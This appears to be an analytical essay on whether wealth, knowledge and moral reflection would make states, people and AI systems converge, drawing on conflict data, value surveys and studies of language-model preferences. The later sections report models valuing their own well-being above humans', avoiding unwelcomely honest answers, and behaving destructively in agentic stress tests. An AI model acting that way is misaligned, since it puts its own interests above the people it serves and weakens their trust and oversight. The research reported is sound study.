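*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models a case where victory does last. Two countries dispute a resource. They choose how much to spend on arms, then whether to fight or settle. If they settle, they can trade, but they may have to arm again for the next negotiation. If they fight, they lose the trade and some of the resource, but the winner saves on arms afterward. In this model, peace is harder to sustain when countries care more about the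 future, because they give those savings more weight. The players in Jiang and colleagues' game had the opposite incentive. Whether foresight helps therefore depends partly on whether one actor could permanently remove its rival from the contest.

The experiment doesn't test satiation either. The students earned about 48 yuan each, worth roughly $11 in purchasing power, and their behavior already differed in the first round, before anyone had earned more than anyone else. They also knew each other's exact strength, so the overconfidence about winning that Boehmer and Sacko attribute to good prospects couldn't arise.

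In January 2025, Jiang and colleagues also surveyed a representative sample of 813 Americans about tensions between the United States and China. On average, respondents put the chance that these would escalate into conflict within ten years at 32 percent if the world economy had good long-term prospects and 45 percent if it was declining. About 58 percent agreed that if "we" show friendliness first, others will respond with peace, even if they later become stronger. These answers are evidence of what the public expects, which may influence leaders, but not of how the two governments would act.

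### Record conflicts and the long peace

The world economy is many times larger than it was in 1946. Yet the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026), whose records begin that year, counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, its highest count so far. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Thirteen of the 65 killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

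A count of conflicts gives a border clash the same weight as a major war, and the world has many more states than in 1946. Most of the 65 conflicts are between a government and an armed group, so they have little bearing on how rich states treat one another. The rise in interstate conflict is harder to reconcile with the argument that wealth makes states fight less. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, notes that several latent border conflicts turned violent, and these are the disputes that development should make less attractive. Gartzke sees Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a return to old-fashioned land grabs, encouraged by Russia's incomplete development. He may be right, but if every act of aggression is explained by saying the aggressor wasn't developed enough, the theory becomes hard to test.

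Optimists usually point instead to the lack of wars between great powers since 1945, apart from the clash between American and Chinese troops in Korea. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), presented this "long peace" as part of a historic decline in violence, which he attributed to commerce and stronger government, among other causes. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) compares the new Uppsala figures with Pinker's thesis and adds that anthropologists have disputed the thesis.

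Statisticians separately object that the long peace might be luck. Suppose a world war is equally likely to start in any year and comes once every 50 years on average. The chance of 80 years without one is then e^(−80/50), or about 20 percent. That chance falls below 5 percent, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after 150 years. If the average gap were 25 years, 80 peaceful years would have only a 4 percent chance. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often one thinks such wars used to happen. Pinker can point to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when great powers fought one another far more often than they did after 1815.

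Aaron Clauset did this more carefully in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), using the wars of 1823 to 2003. He assumed that the rate of new wars and the odds of a war being very large never changed. This process regularly produced both calm periods like the one since 1945 and bursts of violence like the one before it. He estimated that the present pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

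Bear Braumoeller's findings in *Only the Dead* (2019) were gloomier. He found no long-run decline in how readily states use force against one another, apart from a drop at the end of the Cold War, and no decline in how deadly wars become once they start. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård (2020) found some support for the optimists. They modeled wars of all sizes, where earlier work had concentrated on the largest, and concluded that battle deaths per war most likely shifted downward around 1950.

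Very large wars are so rare that a real improvement could go undetected for a century, so Clauset's result doesn't show that the long peace is luck. Still, the long peace is only weak evidence that the world has changed, and even weaker evidence that wealth is the reason.

### What else changed as states grew rich

The countries that grew rich after 1945 also became more democratic and traded more, and some of them acquired nuclear weapons or allies who had them. Gartzke adjusted for all of this, and the link between development and fewer battle deaths remained. But if wealth leads a country to trade more, and trade prevents war, adjusting for trade removes part of wealth's effect. Peace also helps countries grow rich, which may explain some of the correlation.

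Researchers have not settled whether trade by itself reduces conflict. Garfinkel and Syropoulos call the evidence "somewhat mixed" and cite some studies that find countries fight less when they depend on each other's trade, and others that find no significant relation. This matters for the forecast because AI and robots could let each major power make nearly everything at home. Incomes could then rise sharply while the powers lost one of their reasons to stay on good terms. And if fear of nuclear war has kept the peace, growth will not preserve it once a new weapon or defense makes a first strike look safe.

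The record also covers a narrow range of wealth. Researchers can compare countries where people live on $1,000 a year with countries where they live on $100,000, but Drexler's thousandfold expansion would raise the second figure to $100 million. Humans with human appetites made every decision to fight in these datasets, so the data are much weaker evidence about a company that always wants twice the profit, or an AI system that negotiates on its behalf.

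## Would better knowledge and moral reflection bring values together?

People who have all the houses and planes they want can still fight over how everyone else should live. The second argument for optimism in Assadi is that moral, political and religious preferences will become more alike over time. There are three separate reasons to expect this:

- Many disagreements about values may really be about facts, and people will learn more facts.
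- There may be moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, in which case inquiry should find them.
- Even if there are no such truths, people who correct and develop their own values may all end up in the same place.

### The price of disagreement

The socialist and conservative pamphleteers in Assadi print fewer pamphlets than they could if they shared a press. Suppose each has $1,000. Running a press costs a fixed $600, and each pamphlet costs another $1. Working separately, they print 400 pamphlets each, or 800 in total. Two socialists with the same budgets could pool their money, run one press and print 1,400.

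The loss is larger if the pamphlets cancel out. If every conservative pamphlet undoes the effect of one socialist pamphlet, the pair spend $2,000 and change nobody's politics. Both would rather have kept their money. But printing puts the socialist 400 pamphlets ahead if the conservative doesn't print, and keeps the socialist from falling 400 behind if the conservative does. The conservative is in the same position. If each cares more about those 400 pamphlets than about $1,000, both will print. They have a collective action problem even though neither wants anything for themselves. Two AI developers could have the same problem if each hurries because it thinks the other would use a powerful system to build a worse world.

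### Disagreements about facts

Both pamphleteers may ultimately want the poor to live better and disagree only about whether a higher minimum wage would help. Assadi suggests that if many political disputes are like this, better research tools and more time for study should reduce them.

Suppose the socialist is 90 percent sure that a higher minimum wage raises the incomes of the poor, and the conservative is only 10 percent sure. Five studies then appear, each with a result that is three times as likely if the socialist is right. By Bayes' rule, both people should multiply their odds by 3^5 = 243. The conservative's odds go from 1:9 to 27:1, which is 96 percent, and the socialist's confidence rises above 99.9 percent, so they now agree.

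This works only if they also agree on how to interpret the studies. If the conservative thinks the researchers would have published the same results either way, the studies give the conservative no reason to change position, and the gap between the two grows from 80 percentage points to nearly 90. More information therefore doesn't guarantee less disagreement, even between people with identical goals.

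Learning can also expose disagreements that nobody had noticed. Suppose a church and a pediatricians' association both oppose letting AI systems raise children. The pediatricians think the children would do worse, and the church thinks raising children is a human duty. If good studies show the children do just as well, the pediatricians will drop their objection, but the church will still object.

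*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, divides the premises in debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. It notes that the debates persist even though both sides want AI to benefit humanity and want to avoid catastrophe. If most of the dispute is about facts and causes, the argument that knowledge brings people together should be more likely to hold for AI risk.

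### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt to close such a gap. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse humanity never recovers from. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the 11 "concerned" participants, all of them experts. The 11 skeptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

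The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Little of even this small change came from the debate, since many participants said that something else had changed their minds. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

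Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would shift their views the most. One of the best was whether the testing organization ARC Evals, now called METR, would find that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities, such as avoiding deactivation. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

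The groups still disagreed mostly about facts, including how long AI would take to far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. But much of the evidence on these questions may come too late to help anyone prepare. Like the conservative who distrusts the studies, the groups also disagreed about what should count as evidence. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

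This is weak evidence against Assadi, whose argument is about what people will believe after long study with better tools. The organizers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and gave them eight weeks of discussion but few new facts. The result is stronger evidence about the near future. Developers and governments that start this far apart probably can't count on debate to bring them together before they have to decide how fast to build.

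They may not need to agree on the probability, though. One skeptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25 percent chance. The groups were also much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The skeptics' median estimate was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent.

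### The same present, different futures

Anthropic's surveys show a similar divide between an AI developer's staff and the public. In August 2026, the company asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its staff largely the same questions. The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results. But their expectations were far apart, as Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) also describe in *The AI expectations gap*.

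| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (workers only) | Over half |
| Average share of their working hours they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

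When the researchers put these answers into an economic model, the median US adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1 percent.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that this link was very similar in strength. The groups seem to have much the same theory of the labor market but different forecasts of how much work AI will do. Experience should settle this sort of disagreement, because by 2030 everyone will be able to see what AI can do.

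Until then, the gap can still make agreement harder. A developer that expects the economy to grow by 17 percent will consider a six-month delay far more expensive than a legislator who expects 5 percent. The staff may be better informed, since they work with the technology every day. They may also be too optimistic, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company. The survey can't separate these explanations, so each group can pick the one it prefers.

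### If there are moral truths

Some disputes would remain even if everyone knew all the relevant facts. Someone who thinks only happiness matters and someone who thinks freedom matters more can agree completely about what a policy would do and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

Moral realists believe that moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Assadi compares this possibility with physics. We expect people in the distant future to understand physics very well, and if rational inquiry can also investigate morality, we might expect them to understand that well too. Their moral views would then be similar because they would all be close to the truth.

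One weakness of the comparison is that a wrong theory in physics eventually makes a prediction that fails, while it isn't clear what would show that a moral theory is wrong. A moral realist can answer that mathematicians also reach agreement without experiments. But mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, while moral philosophers still argue about how much weight to give to intuition.

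Realists can also point to the end of legal slavery and the spread of equal rights as signs that people have been discovering moral truths. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt this. We judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. Other causes could also explain why countries became more alike. Perhaps liberal values spread because the countries that held them industrialized first and won the major wars. Or perhaps they suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they may weaken once human labor has no economic value.

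Much past progress also came from mistreated groups that organized and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds that a developer had designed to enjoy serving people.

Forethought argues that even if inquiry did uncover the moral truth, most people would probably find it strange, because nothing ties it to what they already want. It might turn out, for example, that it is wrong for parents to favor their own children over strangers, or that the best future consists of minds in a uniform state of bliss. Whether people would act on such a discovery depends partly on how moral beliefs motivate us, and philosophers have two main views on this.

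Internalists hold that a sincere moral belief always gives a person some motivation to act on it, so someone who believes that stealing is wrong is less inclined to steal. If this is right, people who suspect that morality requires them to give something up have a reason not to find out. Forethought compares them to people who would rather not hear a lecture about how much they ought to give to charity.

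Externalists hold that someone can believe an act is wrong and feel no less inclined to do it. If they are right, everyone might accept the same moral theory and carry on as before, like people who agree that they should give more to charity but don't. Their preferences would still differ, and only shared preferences would help them cooperate.

In the internalist case, moral truth brings people together only if most of them look for it. Otherwise, it could leave them further apart than they are now. If half the population accepts an argument for a strange moral conclusion and the other half refuses to consider it, a society that once shared an ordinary morality will be divided.

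Forethought argues that most people want a collection of things they like, including their own power, and seem to have little interest in finding out whether these are the right things to want. It distinguishes wanting particular good things, such as less poverty, from wanting whatever turns out to be best. Someone with only the first kind of motive has no reason to change course on learning that something else would do more good.

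### If there are none

Subjectivists believe that moral claims depend on people's own attitudes. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another for you just because you prefer it. People's preferences differ, so agreement is unlikely under this version. A more sophisticated version uses the preferences you would have after an idealization procedure, which might remove your factual errors, make your views consistent and give you a very long time to think. Assadi notes that if all the relevant actors followed the same procedure and reached the same result, their non-selfish preferences would be shared, even if there were no moral facts to discover.

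Assadi also concedes that there may be many reasonable procedures that lead to different results, and that the same procedure may give different results for people who start with different values.

The choice of reflection procedure could lead people who share the same values to disagree. Suppose two friends both believe that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, that farmed chickens suffer terribly, and that eating them is fine. On reflection, both notice that these beliefs conflict. One stops eating chicken, and the other decides that animal suffering matters less. Both are now more consistent, but they no longer agree. Forethought lists further choices, such as how much weight to give simple theories over gut feelings, and how far from your present values you are willing to let reflection take you. A subjectivist can't easily call one set of choices correct, because doubt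 about objectively correct answers is usually what draws people to subjectivism.

People who adopt the same moral theory can still disagree widely, because the theory leaves many questions open. Forethought calls these questions "free parameters" and gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. Two of them could still disagree about what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best.

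Suppose a given amount of computing power can run either 1,000 simple happy minds or one very complex happy mind. Ana counts every happy mind equally, while Ben thinks a simple mind's happiness counts for one ten-thousandth of a complex mind's. To Ana, the simple minds are worth 1,000 and the complex one is worth 1, so Ben's choice achieves 0.1 percent of the possible value. To Ben, the simple minds are worth 0.1 in total and the complex one is worth 1, so Ana's choice achieves 10 percent. Two convinced utilitarians deciding how to use a galaxy might therefore each think the other's plan would waste most of the possible value.

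Full agreement becomes less likely as the number of open questions grows. Suppose there are ten independent questions, and reflection gives two people an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each. The chance that they agree on all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. They would still agree on eight on average, which could be enough for some purposes.

Forethought questions the common view that reflection would lead humans to agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. It argues that what humans have in common is too vague to settle questions such as Ana and Ben's. Anything strong enough to settle them would probably be a feature of the world itself, such as the nature of good experiences, and might then influence AI systems too. This seems right for exact agreement, but a shared dislike of pain and death may still help a great deal in bringing humans to rough agreement, and we can't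 assume that AI systems would share it.

Assadi also mentions an exotic route to shared preferences from Caspar Oesterheld (2017). In a large enough universe, many distant agents might reason just as we do. Oesterheld argues that each such agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, and therefore pursue a compromise among all their values. Agents who accepted this argument, which relies on a disputed theory of rational choice, would act on similar goals while still caring about different things.

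At most one of realism and subjectivism is true, so an optimist can't add together the hopes each view offers. Suppose someone gives realism a 40 percent chance, and expects values to converge with probability 0.5 if realism is true and 0.1 if it is false. The overall chance of convergence is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, of which 0.20 comes from the case where realism is true. These figures are invented, but they show that much of an optimist's hope may depend on realism, even for someone who thinks realism is probably false.

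### Why present agreement is weak evidence

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought gives three reasons why this agreement may not mean that humanity is close to a shared morality.

One is that these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both build hospitals, because sick people have less pleasure and fewer satisfied desires. They agree today partly because neither can yet get exactly what they want. As technology improves, each will be able to pursue their real goal more directly. The first might want minds in unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would see as a poor sort of life.

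People also have practical reasons to think like their neighbors, since those with unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade. The Mormon Church once treated polygamy as a religious duty. After intense pressure from the US government, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice in 1890. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, as other Americans do, but not because the two groups thought about marriage and reached the same conclusion.

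Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may move further apart as they do more. Forethought compares them to two walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 meters they must still be close together, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Even if their directions differ by only 10 degrees, they will be about 17 miles apart by then. People who can redesign their own minds could take moral reflection much further than anyone has so far.

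The image of the walkers is persuasive only if nothing draws them together. Two people who set out for the same mountain from different villages get closer to each other as they go. Realists and subjectivists disagree about whether morality has a shared destination like this, so the image can't settle whether values would converge. It does show that similar values at the start are weak evidence of similar values later.

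### What superintelligent advisers could change

Advanced AI might make moral reflection far easier. Forethought quotes Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the task. AI advisers could find arguments that no human would have thought of. They could also correct factual mistakes, and correct reasoning errors that a person would readily admit once someone pointed them out. A person could ask an AI to simulate how their views would develop over millions of years, from billions of different starting points.

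Better knowledge would help most with disputes about facts. If a socialist and a conservative trusted the same adviser, it could settle their dispute over what the minimum wage does. But people who can choose among advisers with different training may pick those that already share their outlook, much as politicians choose advisers to help them carry out their program and not to question it.

Advisers also can't make people want the results of reflection. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of thought you would no longer see any reason to put your partner ahead of a stranger. Forethought asks whether you would give the money to a stranger instead. Most people would still buy the present. They might see their wiser self as alien to them, with opinions they have no reason to follow.

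An explanation from the wiser self would not always help either. An argument that would convince you after a million years of study with a better mind may not convince you after an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a priest in ancient Sumer.

William MacAskill warns in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that people might not reflect in time, or might deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity or interests. If governments and companies divide up power during the first years of advanced AI, people who become wiser a century later may find the important choices already made.

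### The right values or just the same ones

MacAskill reports that a surprising number of people think the future would have a good chance of being close to ideal even under a single world ruler, because the ruler would eventually work out what is good and do it. Forethought mainly replies to this kind of hope. It asks whether most people with power will develop accurate moral views and act on them, and it assumes that even small moral errors could lose most of the future's value.

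Actors coordinate more easily when they widely share values that actually motivate them, even if those values are wrong. If every government sincerely wanted to cover the planet with monuments to the same god, they would have little to fight about. Most people today agree that it is acceptable to farm chickens for meat, so they rarely come into serious conflict over it. That agreement doesn't protect the roughly 200 million chickens that people kill each day, which seem to feel pain and fear.

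Some of the objections to moral convergence therefore matter much less for coordination. It may not matter that the moral truth is alien if everyone ignores it and keeps the same conventional morality. Pressure to conform can make people's values more alike, even though the resulting agreement is poor evidence that they are finding the truth. Billions of people taking advice from the same few AI systems might have a similar effect, whatever the quality of the advice.

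The free parameters remain a problem because they make it unlikely that people will agree exactly on anything, true or false. How much this matters depends on what the actors have to decide. Forethought imagines two groups with different ultimate values that each list improvements to the world. Both lists might begin with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, and the groups could work together for a long time before reaching an item they disagreed on.

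In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse describes two attitudes to the world after advanced AI. Some people want a future that keeps recognizably human values, while others hope for worthy successors who may be very different from us. Both groups want to prevent an obvious catastrophe, so they can support the same safety measures today. But if those measures work, the two groups may disagree deeply about what should come next, and by then they will have far more powerful technology to pursue their separate aims. They might still compromise through trade.

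Agreement that comes from mutual dependence may also end when the dependence does. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy because it had to live within the United States. A community whose own AI systems could defend it and make everything it needed would have much less reason to care what its neighbors thought of its morals.

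## Are the values of people and AI systems converging in practice?

On several moral questions, people in different countries have moved further apart since the 1980s, even though most of those countries have grown richer. AI models from rival developers give very similar answers when researchers ask about their values, but their actions are less alike. This evidence shows what ordinary economic growth and AI training have done so far, but not what long reflection would do, since hardly anyone has tried it.

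### Forty years of surveys

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to place each country on two scales:

- **Traditional or secular-rational.** People at the traditional end say God is very important in their lives, want children to learn obedience and faith, take strong pride in their nation and think abortion is never justifiable.
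- **Survival or self-expression.** People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, are wary of trusting others, reject homosexuality and would not sign a petition.

They argue that industrialization moves a society toward secular-rational values, and that the later shift to a service and knowledge economy moves it toward self-expression values. If every country develops, and development always changes values in the same direction, countries should end up with similar values.

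If values are converging across countries, the spread between countries' average answers to a question should shrink over time. Between 1981 and 2022, the survey covered 76 countries at least twice, with 406,185 respondents, and 40 questions about values appeared in all seven rounds. The spread grew on 27 of the 40, including by 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for whether children should learn obedience. Divorce, suicide and abortion were also among the seven questions on which countries diverged most.

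In the survey's first round in each country, about 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest round for each, the figures were 18 percent and 49 percent.

These two countries differ greatly in wealth, but values also diverged between Canada and Hong Kong, which have similar incomes. In both, income per head rose from roughly $25,000 in 2000 to $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Countries with similar incomes still tend to have similar values, and values have converged among neighboring countries even as they have diverged across the world.

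The divergence could be temporary. Suppose acceptance of a practice rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over 60 years in every country, but country B starts 40 years after country A. The gap grows to 0.4 in the first 40 years, stays there for 20 and closes by year 100. Someone who looked only at the first 40 years would see only divergence. The survey offers some support for this, because the spread on the most divisive questions leveled off over the last three rounds. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, also reports a common direction of change. But Pakistan's views on obedience have moved away from Australia's, and the spread that leveled off may never narrow.

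How much diverging values hinder coordination depends largely on which values diverge. Two governments can agree on how to test AI systems while their citizens disagree about divorce. They would find it harder to agree on what AI systems should teach children, or on whether a world body should enforce individual rights. The survey describes the values of the public in each country, and the people who control AI companies and armies may want quite different things.

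### Why values converged in the past

Over a longer period, countries have become more alike in some ways. Nearly all have abolished legal slavery, and Forethought points out that most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago. Whether this convergence continues depends on what caused it.

If liberal values spread because they suit economies that depend on educated workers, the pressure to adopt them will stop once AI systems do nearly all the work. A government that bars half its citizens from employment would then lose very little output. People might keep liberal values out of habit, but rulers who dislike them could abandon them with little economic loss.

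Powerful states also pushed others to change. Britain pressed many countries to give up slavery and the slave trade, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. Globalization added milder pressure to conform. This explanation supports different predictions for a world without human labor. One state with a long lead in AI could impose its values more thoroughly than Britain ever did, while several self-sufficient powers could each ignore what the others thought.

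Or the spread of liberal values may have been partly luck, if liberal countries happened to industrialize first and win the major wars. In that case, the end of human labor wouldn't by itself push values in any direction. The next values to spread would be those of whoever led the transition to advanced AI.

The survey results don't fit the simplest economic explanation well, because growth changed attitudes much more in the West than in most other places. All three explanations could still be partly true, but none of them is a reason to expect values to keep converging on their own once AI does the work, unless one power dominates. Optimists need to point to a different cause of convergence, such as people changing their minds because they have become wiser or better informed, which AI could help with.

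### Measuring what AI models prefer

If people leave more decisions to AI systems, the systems' own preferences could matter as much as survey answers from the public. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each model about each pair several times, in both orders, because models sometimes favor the option listed first.

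They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Their method gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that a model picks x over y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time.

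Utility functions fit the choices of more capable models better. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 percent of the triplets tested. More capable models also had more similar utilities, including across model families. Mazeika and colleagues call this "utility convergence" and suspect that it comes from training on overlapping data.

Developers would not choose some of the shared preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Growing similarity between models is therefore not evidence that they are converging on good values.

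### Similar averages, different decisions

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) found even closer agreement among AI models. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each option expressed a different value, such as security, achievement or benevolence, and gave them to five American and five Chinese models. They then calculated how often each model chose each of ten values. These profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, while the correlations between pairs of 47 American participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

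The contrast probably exaggerates how much more alike the models are than the people are. Each person answered only about 110 questions, and when the same question came up twice, people gave the same answer just 69 percent of the time, so some of the human variation is noise. Profiles are also averages, so two models could have identical profiles and still disagree about every dilemma. This could happen if each chose the benevolent option in half of the dilemmas, but in opposite halves.

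In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for cases where models disagree. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and the researchers scored how strongly each response favored each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 cases. Only one of the 66 possible pairs of models had to disagree for a case to count, but in more than 70,000 cases the disagreement was substantial across most of the models.

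Some of these differences were between companies. Anthropic's Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini models on emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models on efficiency. Models from the same company also disagreed in many cases, often because the principles OpenAI publishes for its models conflict or leave room for interpretation.

The findings are compatible. Models from different developers largely agree about which values matter in everyday advice but often disagree when two of those values conflict. People who negotiate over AI policy face many such conflicts, for example between openness and security, so the averages may overstate agreement.

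### Chinese models and American answers

Chinese and American models differ less in their values than one might expect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from each country on two sets of questions: a questionnaire about moral concerns such as loyalty, equality and purity, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the tilt toward American answers was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese citizen, reduced the tilt slightly.

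The moral questionnaire doesn't distinguish well between the Chinese and American publics, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. The World Values Survey result is more convincing. It also fits earlier findings, summarized in *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), that models tend to answer like people in Western countries even when the question is in another language.

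In surveys, Western publics have been moving away from the rest of the world on questions of tolerance, while models built in both China and the United States give answers closer to Western views. If billions of people take advice from such models, other publics might move toward Western views too. Governments that notice this shift might also decide to train the models differently.

### One model, many sets of answers

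Comparing the values of two models assumes that each has a stable set of values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by repeating part of Mazeika and colleagues' experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, while varying the task each model was doing when it chose between outcomes. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task.

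The models' broad order of preferences hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, and they still ranked saving a life above receiving money. But 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied about 2.5-fold. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. When it was writing a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other tasks for none. A safety test that covered only one of these tasks could miss the preference.

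What a model writes as neutral on a political topic also depends on the language of the prompt. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, every model wrote passages in favor, passages against and passages that were supposed to be neutral. The study then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did.

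Switching from an American model to a Chinese one may therefore change what counts as neutral less than switching from Arabic to English. The models varied between languages in much the same way, so convergence between developers need not bring users in different countries closer together. Still, the differences between languages matched the known cultural values of their speakers no better than chance. All the models received the same translated phrases, so the translations may explain part of these differences. The exact wording of a request mattered more than either language or model, accounting for 88 percent of all the variation.

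### When models have to act

A model's stated preferences may be a poor guide to its behavior. Huang and colleagues compared the values that models expressed on a standard questionnaire with those behind their choices in the Reddit dilemmas, and found a correlation of only about 0.3. The correlation for humans was slightly higher, at about 0.4. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that carry out tasks by themselves, reports that the gap between stated values and behavior widens once models can act. In stress tests, models that gave good answers to moral questions sometimes behaved destructively when their goals conflicted or they faced social pressure.

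*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the preferences of 20 models from ten providers by giving each model a choice between two tasks and making it begin the one it picked. As Mazeika and colleagues had found, more capable models had more consistent preferences. When the tasks were questions to answer, the models had similar preferences, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between pairs, and all of them avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. When the tasks were professional work, the correlation fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, and the preferences of a few pairs of models had almost nothing in common.

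The models were also asked to write about anything they liked. Of the 400 essays they produced, 84 percent were contemplative, and memory and attention were common themes. When the models instead had free time with a computer and web access, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

These differences are modest, and a preference for astronomy is unlikely to cause a conflict. But they suggest that models that write similarly can behave differently, and the differences were widest where models had the most freedom. How strongly the preferences drive what models do is also unclear. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices that seven models made between new pairs of outcomes. But according to Wang and colleagues' summary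 of the study, its attempt to use those preferences to make models work harder had no reliable effect.

### What similar models would have in common

Shared training is a simpler explanation for why models are becoming alike than the one a moral realist might hope for, that more intelligent minds discover the same moral truths. Developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods to turn a model into a helpful assistant, so agreement among twenty models is far weaker evidence of moral truth than agreement among twenty independent thinkers. Wang and colleagues could not examine the models before their final stages of training, so it is hard to tell which preferences come from the data and which from later adjustments. A better test would compare capable models trained on separate bodies of text.

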